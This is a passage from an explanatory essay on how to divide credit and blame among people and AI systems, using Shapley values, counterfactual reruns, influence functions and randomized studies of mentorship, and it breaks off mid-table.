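The 90% figure describes the judges as a group. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show how well each one performed. They did find that differences between judges persist: when they split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, the results for the two halves had a correlation of 0.64, after allowing for noise. A court could reasonably conclude that some of its judges override well, but it often couldn't tell which ones. The Dane County results compare ways of deciding, so they show whether providing the score helped on average but don't rank judges.

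Neither method can show whether a particular override was right. In the invented example of 100 defendants, extending the line might show that about three of the ten people jailed against advice would have missed court, but not which three. In the trial, the judge either saw a defendant's score or didn't, and nobody knows what the judge would have decided about that person otherwise.

A visible outcome doesn't show whether a single override was right either, since a released man may miss court even though nine out of ten people in his position would have turned up. Judging the override still requires experts to rate the risk, as hospital panels do for pharmacists' corrections.

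## How is credit divided when several people and AI systems acted?

Suppose an AI system drafts a contract with a fee of €10,000 a year, although the parties agreed on €10,000 a month. Ana reviews the draft and corrects the fee. Ben then reviews and approves it. He would have caught the error if Ana had missed it. If neither had reviewed the draft, their client would have lost €110,000 a year.

The simplest way to divide the credit is to imagine removing one person and see whether the result changes. Lawyers call this the "but for" test. Either Ana or Ben would have corrected the fee without the other, so under this test neither gets any credit for saving €110,000. If credit were based on a log of corrections, Ana would get all of it, because Ben's entry is an ordinary approval.

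Courts have met the same problem. In a 1995 decision excerpted by the legal research company Alexi, California's Supreme Court noted that the "but for" test works well in most situations but is the wrong one when either of two causes could have produced the result alone. A standard fix in philosophy, which Andreas and Guenther (2022) describe, is to check whether the result depends on one cause when the other is absent. If Ben were on holiday, the error would get through unless Ana caught it, so her review counts as a cause, and so does his by the same reasoning. This method doesn't determine how much credit each should get.

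### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives each contributor the average difference they make across every possible order in which the contributors could join the group. If Ana or Ben joins first, that person makes the whole difference and the other adds nothing, so each gets one half on average. These orders are hypothetical, so it doesn't matter that Ana actually read the contract first.

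In general, for n contributors, the share of contributor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. |S| is the number of people in the group, v(S) is the result that the group would have achieved, and the factor with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For Ana, the only such groups are nobody and Ben alone, each with a weight of one half:

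φ(Ana) = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

One contribution can be useless without the other. For example, a junior engineer sees that a software agent is about to delete a customer's backups, but she doesn't have permission to stop it. She warns the engineer on call, who has permission but hadn't noticed anything. He stops the agent.

| | Two reviewers | Warning and response |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented by the first person alone | Yes | No |
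| Harm prevented by the second person alone | Yes | No |
| Harm prevented by both | Yes | Yes |
| Credit under the "but for" test | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases, even though the law firm needed only one of its two reviewers on this contract and the software company needed both engineers. A manager who saw only the equal shares might drop one person from each pair and lose the backups. The shares also don't show that the warning was useful only because someone acted on it.

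The calculation also needs results for groups that never acted alone. If the engineer on call would have noticed the danger by himself in four out of ten such cases, his share rises to 0.7 and the junior engineer's falls to 0.3. No log records how often he would have noticed it by himself. With ten contributors, there are 1,024 possible groups, and only the group of all ten did the work.

### When a proposal works through someone else's response

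The Shapley value does not account for the order in which events actually happened, but that order often explains how an action had its effect. For example, a program's treatment recommendation affects a patient directly if the clinician accepts it. The recommendation also affects what the clinician does next, and the program then reacts to the patient's new condition.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, propose a way to measure the part of an effect that passes through a particular person or program. Suppose a program recommends treatment C, the clinician lets it stand, and the patient dies. If the program had recommended treatment E, the patient would have lived. To find out how much of that difference would have come through the clinician, an analyst takes three steps:

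1. Work out what the clinician would have done, then and later, if the program had recommended E.
2. Keep the recommendations that the program actually made, including C.
3. Combine the actual recommendations with the clinician's responses from step 1, and estimate the patient's chance of survival.

That chance, minus the actual outcome (0 for a death), is the clinician-specific effect. Two invented versions of the case show the difference:

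| What E was | Clinician's response to E | Result of combining that response with C | Clinician-specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right treatment | Accepts it | C goes ahead and the patient dies | 0 |
| An obvious mistake | Replaces it with the right treatment | The patient gets the right treatment and lives | 1 |

Recommending E would have saved the patient in both versions. But in the second, the recommendation would have helped only by alarming the clinician, so it would be wrong to conclude that the program should have made it.

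### The sepsis simulation

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated patient with sepsis. The simulation represents the patient by four vital signs and whether they have diabetes. In each of up to 20 rounds, an AI system recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A simulated clinician accepts the recommendation or replaces it. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives all 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

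The researchers gave the AI system slightly wrong probabilities, so it overrated antibiotics and underrated vasopressors. The clinician chose treatments using the correct probabilities. A "trust" setting determined how often the clinician overrode the system.

At each trust level, the researchers collected 100 failed treatments and looked for single actions that, if changed, would have prevented the failure with an estimated probability of at least 80%. They found 9,197 such actions in all. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI system's actions in this group had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In these cases, a different recommendation would have helped largely because the clinician would have responded differently. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation. At that point, the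 clinician's effect was still positive under an older measure, which follows effects along chosen causal paths.

The "clinician" in this experiment is a program with the same tendency to override for every patient. Real clinicians override more when something looks wrong, so the percentages don't apply to hospitals.

The method also has to keep the patient's luck the same when it changes a treatment, so its estimates depend on whether a patient who responded unusually well to one drug would also have responded unusually well to another. The records can't settle this, because different causal models can fit the same records but give different answers for the same patient. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the possible outcomes have a fixed order and that better luck never moves a patient down it. In a separate game whose true causal model they knew, choosing the wrong order could make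 the estimates much less accurate. They had no true model for the sepsis patients, but they repeated that analysis with five other orders and found similar patterns. This supports the averages more than the result for any one patient.

### Dividing the effect of one missed override

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) extends the method by dividing an action's total effect between the patient's changing condition and everyone's later decisions. In one example, the simulated clinician accepts a recommendation for ventilation in round 10 and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the recommendation and given vasopressors instead, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

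The researchers get from 0 to 82% in two moves. They first keep the round-10 treatment as it was but change all later decisions to what they would have been after the override. This raises the chance of success to 37.4%. They then change the round-10 treatment itself, so that its effect on the patient's body is included too, which adds the other 44.6 points. A Shapley calculation divides the 37.4 points between the clinician's later decisions and the AI system's:

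| Route of the effect | Points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's condition | 44.6 | 54.4% |
| AI system's later recommendations | 21.7 | 26.5% |
| Clinician's later decisions | 15.7 | 19.1% |
| Total | 82.0 | 100% |

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using such a table to limit blame. A clinician new to the system could be expected to foresee how a drug would affect the patient, but not how the system would change its later recommendations. On that view, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for not overriding the system. The decimal place means little, because the percentage combines a simulation with a moral judgement about what a clinician should foresee.

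The shares could also have been different if the researchers had changed the patient's condition first and the later decisions second.

In a larger test with 8,728 actions, the separately measured effects of the clinician and the AI system did not add up to their joint effect, with a discrepancy as large as 95%. This can happen when either party alone would prevent the whole loss, as with the two reviewers, whose separate effects add up to twice the loss. Shapley shares always add up to the joint effect.

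### Rerunning a team of AI agents

When all the contributors are programs, researchers can sometimes run the alternative instead of modelling it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, did this with teams of language-model agents that work by writing messages to one another. If the record contains everything that the later agents read, the value of one message can be measured as follows:

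1. Restore the record to the point just before the message.
2. Have the same agent write several alternative messages.
3. Let the later agents finish the job several times from each alternative, and average the scores.
4. Subtract the average score of the other alternatives.

If an agent writes four plans that lead to a correct answer in 100%, 50%, 25% and 25% of runs, the credit for the first plan is its success rate minus the average of the other three. That is 100% minus 33%, or 67 percentage points.

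In one experiment, an agent wrote a plan for solving a maths problem and a second agent wrote the solution. Chen and colleagues ranked alternative plans using four runs of each, then compared the ranking with one based on 16 fresh runs. The rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two rankings based on 16 runs per plan correlated at only 0.73, so 0.69 was close to the best achievable. When a model trained on the same runs predicted each plan's value, the correlation was 0.29.

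They also used the credit to train the two agents. The table gives average accuracy on a set of maths problems called MATH500 over five training runs:

| Source of credit during training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A model's prediction of value | 69.3% |
| One score shared by the whole team | 74.5% |
| Rerunning the later steps | 82.8% |

These agents were small models limited to short answers. With longer answers, rerunning raised the average score on four maths tests by 2.26 points over the untrained model, while using the predicted values raised it by 1.17.

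Rerunning can't detect a very small difference. Chen and colleagues split the runs for each message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. With two agents, the correlation between the rankings was 0.64. In a chain of ten, it was 0.01 for the opening message, because changing that message hardly affected the final answer.

### Why this doesn't work for a colleague

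Nobody can restore a pharmacist to her state of mind at 09:31, because she remembers the case and the record leaves out most of what shaped her decision, such as a similar patient the week before. Chen and colleagues call such influences hidden state, and their method gives no guarantee when hidden state affects what happens next. So an analyst has to model the pharmacist's response, as Waymo had to model other drivers in its replays. Showing the case to ten other pharmacists would help, but their usual response may not be the one she would have given.

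Rerunning still works when only software acts after a person's correction, as with the agent stopped before it deleted the wrong files. The company whose engineer told a coding agent that its program mishandled leap years could compare ten runs that include her message with ten that replace it with "carry on". If the agent fixed the fault in nine of the first ten runs and three of the second ten, her message raised the chance of a fix by about 60 percentage points. If a colleague reviewed the code afterwards, the company would also have to repeat or model that review.

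Rerunning also costs money, because each new run needs a score. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a statistical model to existing runs. In its basic form, the model treats the team's score as a sum of separate contributions, one for each agent's action. Each agent gets credit for its own contribution and for how its action changes what later agents do. In training on Python coding tasks, the shortfall from the best possible score was 61% smaller than with a shared team score.

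A similar model could be fitted to records of people's work, though analysts would also have to estimate how each person responds to others. Adding the two engineers' separate contributions would give the wrong result, because neither contribution was worth anything alone. Deshmukh and colleagues can add terms for pairs of agents, but to do the same, a company would need many records in which each member of a pair sometimes acted without the other.

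### What would have happened instead?

To remove an action, an analyst has to put something in its place. The pharmacist's check could be compared with no check, a check by an average colleague, or a simple rule about kidney function. She would probably get the most credit when compared with no check and much less when compared with a good colleague.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) demonstrates this with a small computer game. A player must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, which takes 13 steps. If random moves replace the player's moves, every step gets similar credit because one wrong move can ruin the sequence, though steps after the door get somewhat less because even random moves sometimes reach the goal from there. If the replacement is a program that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get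 almost no credit, since the program would have taken them anyway. Picking up the key and opening the door still get credit because the program can't do either.

Both sets of figures are correct. A hospital should compare the pharmacist's check with no check when deciding whether to have pharmacists check doses at all, and compare two pharmacists with each other when deciding which of them to put on a difficult ward.

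Chen and colleagues point out that an agent expecting a plan may behave oddly if the message containing it is deleted, so deletion measures the value of having any plan rather than the value of that particular plan.

### No rule is fair in every way

Even if we knew exactly what every group would have achieved, someone would still have to choose a rule for dividing credit. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several rules for dividing blame, meaning a team's shortfall from the best result it could have achieved. In one experiment, four agents all made the same wrong move. The table gives the total blame under three rules, as a percentage of the shortfall. The Banzhaf index is like the Shapley value but gives every possible group equal weight.

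| Agents who needed to move differently | "But for" test | Shapley value | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four | 400% | 100% | 50% |
| Any two of the four | 0% | 100% | 150% |

Only the Shapley value always adds up to the actual shortfall, but it has a different flaw. Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- The blame adds up to the whole shortfall.
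- People who contributed equally to the shortfall get equal blame.
- Anyone whose choices made no difference in any group gets none.
- Nobody gets more blame for doing better while everyone else's behaviour stays the same.

The Shapley value breaks the last condition. Suppose a clinician can either check every dose that a program proposes or check none. Checking catches every error but makes 20 doses in 100 late. The table shows how many of 100 patients get the right dose on time:

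| | Clinician checks every dose | Clinician checks none |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty program | 80 | 70 |
| Perfect program | 80 | 100 |

The hospital has the faulty program, so the clinician should check, which leaves the result 20 short of the ideal 100. The clinician's blame is the average of what is gained by improving their behaviour before the program is replaced and after. Improving it before gains nothing, because checking is already the best choice. Improving it after gains 20, because the clinician can stop checking. The blame is therefore 10. For a clinician who checks nothing, the two gains are 10 and 0, so the blame is 5. The clinician who checks gets twice as much blame despite serving ten more patients.

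Triantafyllou and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation in which one agent could override another for a penalty. Under the "but for" rule, the overriding agent got the least blame when it had a correct picture of how the other agent behaved. This was not true under the Shapley value. An organisation that wants good overrides may therefore prefer a rule like "but for", even though its shares of blame don't add up to the total.

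Incomplete records make unfair blame more likely. In the simulations, relying on a single best guess about how the agents behaved typically gave an agent too much blame, and more so as the guesses got worse. A proposed alternative is to calculate each agent's blame under every plausible account of the behaviour and use the lowest figure. This protects agents from undeserved blame but leaves more of the shortfall unexplained.

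### Crediting the team

One alternative is to credit the team without calculating individual shares. The law firm can say with some confidence that its review process saved the client €110,000 a year. A claim that Ana saved €55,000 of that depends on the rule for dividing credit and on guesses about Ben. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that a single team result doesn't contain enough information to determine each member's part.

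However, a shared score is a poor guide to individual improvement, because each member's score goes up and down with everyone else's luck and mistakes. Deshmukh and colleagues found that, in simulated teams of 16, the error in estimating an individual's credit was 30 times as large with a shared score as with their method. The maths agents also learned less from a shared score than from reruns. These results are for software, but a shared score gives people no more information than it gives software about which of their own actions helped.

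A sensible compromise is to credit the team for the outcome, record what each person did and calculate individual effects only when a decision depends on them. Suppose the law firm wants to know whether to keep its second reviewer. It could have Ana and Ben independently check the same 100 contracts, each of which contains one known error. If each reviewer catches 80 errors and together they catch 96, removing either one would let 16 more errors through. The Shapley value would credit each with 48 errors, which doesn't help the firm decide whether to keep both. If they both catch the same 80, the second review catches no additional errors, and the firm might do better to find a reviewer who notices different things.

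## Can a correction be traced into what the AI system later does?

When Ana corrects the fee in a draft contract, she fixes that contract. Her correction can also prevent the same mistake in later contracts, but only if it reaches the AI system that drafts them. It then also counts as mentorship, because it affects later work.

### Three ways a correction can last

- The law firm can store the correction as an instruction that the system reads before each draft, such as "check whether the agreed fee is monthly or annual". Developers call a longer package of instructions, often with templates and code, a skill.
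- The system's developer can add the corrected contract to the examples used in training.
- Ana can compare two drafts and mark the better one. The developer uses many such judgements to train a reward model, which scores the main system's outputs during its own training.

A stored instruction is the easiest to trace, because anyone can remove the text and run the system again. A training example is harder because its effect is spread over millions or billions of numbers inside the model (its parameters), so the developer has to retrain the model without it. A preference judgement is harder still, because it first changes the reward model and affects the main system only through the scores the reward model gives.

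### The with-and-without test

Suppose the firm has the system draft the same 50 contracts twice, changing only whether it reads Ana's rule. The system gets the fee wrong in 12 drafts without the rule and in 5 with it. On this evidence, the rule prevents 7 errors in 50 drafts. The firm should leave out the contract that prompted the rule and include some contracts the rule doesn't apply to, since the rule could cause mistakes in those.

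But drafts vary from run to run, so if the firm repeated the test four more times, it might get these invented results:

| Wrong fees in 50 drafts | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 12 | 9 | 14 | 8 | 11 | 10.8 |
| With the rule | 5 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 7.8 |

The rule now seems to prevent three errors rather than seven. Repeated runs show how much of a difference is due to chance, but they don't make up for a narrow choice of tasks. If all 50 contracts are leases, the firm learns little about how the rule affects employment contracts.

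*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this chance variation by running coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. Results still varied when the models' temperature was set to zero, which should remove the randomness. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a two-point gain on these tasks takes about nine runs, and a one-point gain takes about 36. With only 50 tasks, the variation would be roughly three times as large, so two single runs could easily differ by three or four failures even with no rule added.

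The firm should also do both sets of runs at about the same time. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) compares some of its skills with older runs and acknowledges that the hosted model may have changed in between. Some studies have no "without" runs. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) reports that nine kinds of error never recurred after developers wrote rules against them. That is encouraging, but some of the errors might not have recurred even without the rules.

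### Many stored instructions have little effect

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the with-and-without test on 98 public programming skills. It used ten tasks written for each skill and tried every task with four combinations of model and agent software. On average, agents passed 76.6% of the checks without the skill and 76.9% with it. Four skills helped significantly, two did harm, and the other 92 had no detectable effect.

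With 98 tests at the usual 5% threshold, up to about five skills could appear to matter by chance, so some of the six effects may not be real. The two largest are more convincing because they were in the same direction in all four combinations. One skill raised results by 17.7 points because it got agents to use a standard software library that they otherwise used only half the time. The other lowered results by 17.0 points.

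A skill's effect also depends on the system that uses it. When Han and colleagues changed the agent software but kept the same model, 40 of the 98 skills switched between helping and hurting. Much of this may be noise, since they ran each task only once each way. A skill may also become unnecessary when a newer model passes the same tests without it, according to Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*. Ana's rule could therefore stop having a measurable effect next year, even though it's still correct.

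Pass rates can miss changes in how an agent works. In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), skills raised the average pass rate by only 0.34 points over 49 tasks, but the runs with and without them differed in 696 ways. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each task was run only once with skills and once without, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that even runs with the same setup usually diverge early.

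An agent may also read a rule and not follow it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took past corrections from one person's work with coding agents and tested whether six models followed the preferences behind them on later tasks. The models complied 31.6% of the time without the rules, 55.0% with the rules as text, and 70.1% when software also checked their work against the rules. The written rules therefore raised compliance by 23.4 percentage points, and crediting them with the full 55.0% would make their effect look more than twice as large as it was.

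### From an intervention to a skill

Yan, Lei and colleagues (*From Watching to Steering*, 2026) built VibeTrace, a system that records where a skill came from. They first interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents (eight software engineers, two product managers and two designers). These users wanted to correct an agent at a particular step without restarting the whole task, and were tired of repeating the same corrections.

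VibeTrace shows the agent's work as a diagram of steps. A user can comment on a step, judge the final result, or go back to an earlier step and send the agent in a new direction. The system then turns the intervention into a skill:

1. A language model judges whether the intervention is reusable, informative and safe to apply elsewhere.
2. It compares the agent's original course with the corrected one and writes down when the lesson applies, what should change and how to proceed.
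3. It proposes to create, revise, merge or remove a skill, and attaches the user's feedback and the record of the agent's steps.
4. Another check estimates whether the change is correct and would save time, computing and tool use. Only the best proposals go into the skill library.

In one case, an agent building a meal-suggestion app chose the colours and style without asking. The user went back to the step before the agent started building and told it to agree on the design first. VibeTrace turned this correction into a skill, and on a later project the agent asked about the design before building.

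Yan and colleagues ran three tests. Twenty people answered questions about agents' work, and they were right 95% of the time with VibeTrace's diagrams and 76% with ordinary logs. Eight experts used the system on two assigned tasks and rated it highly. The third test measured the skills themselves. VibeTrace built its library from 30 programming tasks, and then an agent attempted 20 new tasks five times each:

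| Skills available | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Skills from the agent's own work | 65% |
| Skills from its work plus feedback | 68% |

The middle row separates the effect of feedback from what the system could learn by itself. But the feedback in this test was automated. The benchmark's checker determined whether each attempt had failed, and the researchers' software then sent a standard message, such as an instruction to look harder for the root cause. The gain is only three passes in 100 attempts, which could easily be luck, though the skills with feedback did cut costs by 15.5% compared with no skills. The design shows how to keep a correction's provenance, but the test doesn't measure how much human corrections improve later work.

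### Removing one training example

For training data, the equivalent of the with-and-without test is leave-one-out retraining. A developer trains one model on all the data and another on all but one example, then compares them. Training is random too, so the developer has to repeat both. To check 50 examples one at a time on GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 more, each with a different example removed.

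An influence function estimates the result without retraining. It calculates how some behaviour of the model, f, would change if one training example, i, had slightly more weight:

influence of i = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓᵢ for its error on example i. ∇ℓᵢ is the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. H describes how sharply the average error on the whole training set curves as the parameters move, so H⁻¹ shows how far they would move in response to the push. ∇f shows how much that movement would change the behaviour. Removing one of n examples reduces its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in f is −1/n times the influence.

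Suppose a model predicts delivery times by averaging five past deliveries, which took 20, 20, 20, 20 and 40 minutes. It predicts 24 minutes. With half the squared error as ℓ and the prediction as f, both H and ∇f are 1, and the influence of the slow delivery is 40 − 24 = 16. Under the formula, removing it would lower the prediction by an estimated 16/5, or 3.2 minutes. The true drop is 4 minutes, because the other four deliveries average 20. With 99 deliveries of 20 minutes and one of 40, the estimate is 0.198 minutes and the true drop is 0.2. The estimate is much closer, but the slow delivery also has far less effect on the prediction.

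The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error, with the error rising in every direction from there. Large models don't usually meet these assumptions, because developers tend to stop training earlier, and the error may be flat or fall in some directions. H is also far too large to calculate for a model with billions of parameters, so researchers use approximations. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that training on the same data can produce different models, so an example's influence is better described over many training runs than for one.

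Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how well three such approximations find the examples behind a behaviour. They trained small language models on a full dataset and on the same data with every sentence showing a certain grammatical pattern or fact removed. For cases that only the full-data model got right, they checked how many of the ten examples ranked most influential were among the removed sentences. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% were. For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% were, although a simple word search found them perfectly. For facts, at most 35% were. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the pattern, so they may have helped the model learn it. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on these scores could lead to unfair payment or blame.

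### Finding biased preference judgements

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the formula to reward models. They took 15,000 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful of two answers, and changed 6.56% of the choices to favour longer answers. They then trained a reward model on these comparisons and measured its error on a separate set in which the better answer was also short. They flagged a training comparison as possibly biased if giving it more weight would increase that error.

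A changed choice scored as more suspicious than an unchanged one in about 80% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. For choices that favoured flattery or agreement with the user, the figure was 71%. In the original data, reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious choices to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. They considered 38 of the suspicious choices correct, so a high score justifies checking a choice again but doesn't prove it was a mistake.

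Min and colleagues also simulated an expert, Alice, who had time to label only 432 comparisons, and a less skilled labeller, Bob, who labelled 8,218. Both judged answers on correctness, coherence, complexity and length, but Bob gave these the wrong weights. They used influence scores to find which of Bob's choices made the reward model agree more or less with Alice's, then used the results to adjust his weights. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%. A real labeller would have to understand such advice and change how they work. The scores also measure influence on the reward model, not on the system later trained with it.

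### What robots learn from corrections

Robotics researchers often train on human corrections together with other data, which obscures the effect of the corrections alone. In *π∗0.6*, Physical Intelligence (2025) more than doubled its robots' output on some of the hardest tasks, but it trained them on their own attempts as well as on human corrections.

*EgoRecovery* (2026) isolates the human contribution better by comparing training sets of equal cost. A robot trained on 80 robot recordings of recovery from failure recovered 60% of the time. With 50 of those recordings and 300 cheaper human demonstrations, it recovered 85% of the time. A mix of 20 robot recordings and 600 human demonstrations was less effective, so the human demonstrations helped but could not replace the robot recordings.

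Some corrections make a robot perform worse. In *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026), three simulated users took turns correcting a simulated robot arm, and one of them taught it to put objects in the wrong place. The arm succeeded in 33% of attempts, compared with 60% when the researchers reran everything without that user.

Everything had to be rerun because the other users' corrections depended on what the robot had already learned. This dependence matters most when people only nudge the robot. If a nudge moves the robot 30% of the way towards what the person wants, 70% of the recorded action is still the robot's own, including habits it learned from someone else. Deleting one person's data then leaves part of that person's influence in the other users' data.

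### Why one person's share is small and unstable

Suppose Ana and 199 other lawyers correct the same mistake about monthly and annual fees, and training on all 200 corrections lowers the error rate from 24% to 10%. As with the two reviewers, removing Ana's correction alone would change almost nothing, because training would still include the other 199. The Shapley value could divide the 14-point reduction equally, but Ana's share would be only 0.07 points.

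Even if her correction did lower the error rate by 0.07 points, the developer could hardly detect it. If the rate typically varies by one point between training runs, the developer would need more than 1,600 runs with her correction and as many without it to distinguish the effect from chance. With fewer runs, she might rank first among the 200 one month and last the next.

Pathak and Krishna found such instability with only six users. They estimated each user's influence by retraining from the log without that user, but the ranking this produced had a correlation of only 0.25 with the one from full reruns. Ranking users by their number of corrections did about as well. Using the log worked much better for identifying one clearly harmful user among three, succeeding in 85% to 95% of runs.

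### What a developer could tell Ana

A developer could truthfully make statements like these, using the invented figures above:

| How the correction lasted | Statement |
|---|---|
| Stored rule | "Your correction became a rule. In five runs of 50 test drafts, wrong fees averaged 10.8 without it and 7.8 with it." |
| Training example | "We trained this version on your correction and 199 similar ones. Together they lowered the error rate from 24% to 10%, but we can't measure your share." |
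| Preference judgement | "Your choice was one of 15,000 that we used to train the reward model. We don't know how it affected the drafts." |

The developer can make the second statement only after training the model several times with and without the whole group of corrections, which takes far less training than testing each lawyer's corrections separately. None of the statements means that Ana prevented an error in a particular client's contract.

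## How can the effect of mentorship be measured in other people's work?

A developer can measure the effect of Ana's correction by training a model with and without it, but no one can rerun a colleague's career without a piece of advice. When the nurse catches an AI charting assistant's surname mix-up months after a senior colleague's warning, the log shows only her own name. By then she has read hundreds of charts, talked to other nurses and perhaps missed a mix-up herself, so she may not know whether she would have caught this one without the warning.

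She could write "Maria told me to check surnames" in the reason field. That would record who taught her, but not whether the lesson changed her work.

### What a sound comparison needs

Suppose a hospital has 80 new nurses and randomly chooses 40 of them for lessons with a senior colleague. Before the lessons and again six months later, all 80 check a set of charts with planted mix-ups, and nobody helps them. The results are invented:

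| | Mix-ups caught before | Six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| No lessons | 50% | 70% | +20 points |

The lessons raised the catch rate by 10 points. The nurses would have gained the other 20 points anyway through practice and their own effort. A hospital that tested only the nurses who had lessons would credit the mentor with all 30 points, three times the true effect.

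The hospital has to choose at random which nurses are taught, because otherwise mentors often pick promising learners, or managers send them the ones who are struggling. It also has to keep the groups apart. If the taught nurses pass the lesson on to the others, the others' results improve and the lessons look less useful, even though they have reached more people. The hospital should follow up nurses who leave, since the weakest may leave first.

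The nurses take the test without help because help can improve people's work without teaching them anything. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of experiments, describes a trial with 452 programming students in Munich. They spent 90 minutes on an exercise with an AI tutor, with ChatGPT or with no AI. Both AI groups scored higher on the exercise, but on a supervised test without AI, neither had learned more than the third group.

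AI can also improve people's results when they work without it. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and students did better in supervised, in-person exams. The trial of 7,200 students measured the combined effect of the instructors' designs and the AI, so it doesn't show how much the instructors' knowledge of their students added.

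### Spreading the habits of the best support staff

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an assistant that passed on the habits of skilled workers. They had data on 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered customers' technical questions by chat for a business-software company. From late 2020, the company gave 1,636 of them the assistant, which was built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It suggested replies and linked to relevant documents, and staff could edit or ignore its suggestions.

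The assistant's maker had trained it on past chats and given extra weight to those of top performers. The assistant could therefore pick up habits that experts find hard to put into words, such as knowing when to ask another question before offering a solution.

Staff with the assistant resolved 2.5 chats an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 resolved by staff who never had it, but most of that difference has other causes. Those who later got the assistant were already resolving 2.0 chats an hour before they had it, and people improve with experience. Training places were limited, so members of the same team got the assistant at different times. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare each person's improvement with that of co-workers who didn't have it yet, much as the hospital compares its two groups of nurses. They estimated that the assistant added 0.30 chats an hour, or 15%.

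Less skilled and less experienced staff gained about 30%. Staff who had the assistant did as well after two months on the job as staff without it did after more than six. The most skilled staff handled slightly more chats an hour but resolved a slightly smaller share of them, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

The novices might have learned from the suggestions or merely copied them. To find out, the researchers looked at chats during outages, when the assistant stopped working. Staff who had used it for only a month were hardly faster during an outage than before they got it. After three months, they were clearly faster. This improvement appeared among people who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them.

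This is fairly good evidence of learning, but outages were rare, and customers may have had different problems on those days. The researchers also knew only how long each chat during an outage lasted, not whether the problem was solved. The people who followed suggestions chose to do so and may have been keener learners anyway.

The study measures the effect of the whole assistant, including the document links and extra training to favour sympathetic replies, so it doesn't isolate what the experts contributed. To measure their contribution, the company would have to give some staff an assistant trained without the extra weight on top performers' chats. Even then, it would learn only the experts' joint contribution, because any one person's is hard to trace for the same reasons that single training examples are hard to trace in a model.

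### Paying the people who trained the assistant

Managers at the company estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical worker's pay. The bonuses depended on targets such as chats per hour, so experts earned nothing extra under those targets when their chats helped novices.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that when a company trains AI on its workers' conversations, the training data a worker produces is part of that worker's productivity. They suggest that paying workers in a way that encourages them to contribute could become important, but they don't propose a formula. The top performers followed more and more of the assistant's suggestions over time, even though this seemed to make their chats slightly worse. The researchers are partly concerned that if these workers stop working out new solutions, later versions of the assistant will have fewer good examples to learn from.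 They found no such decline during the study.

One manager said that some contact centres already have skilled staff review the assistant's suggestions and write better ones. This at least makes the teaching part of someone's job, and it records who wrote what.

### Giving tutors an expert's suggestions

*Tutor CoPilot* passes expertise from experienced teachers to tutors through a language model. Researchers had earlier asked the teachers to think aloud about how they respond to pupils' mistakes, and used the teachers' reasoning to guide the model. A tutor chatting with a pupil about a maths problem can press a button to get three suggested replies. The tutor can edit, replace or ignore them, and the pupil never sees the tool.

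Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Tutor CoPilot*, tested it with 783 tutors and more than 1,000 pupils in the southern United States. They randomly gave some of the tutors access for about seven weeks in spring 2024. The table shows how often pupils passed a short test at the end of the session:

| Tutors | Without access | With access | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
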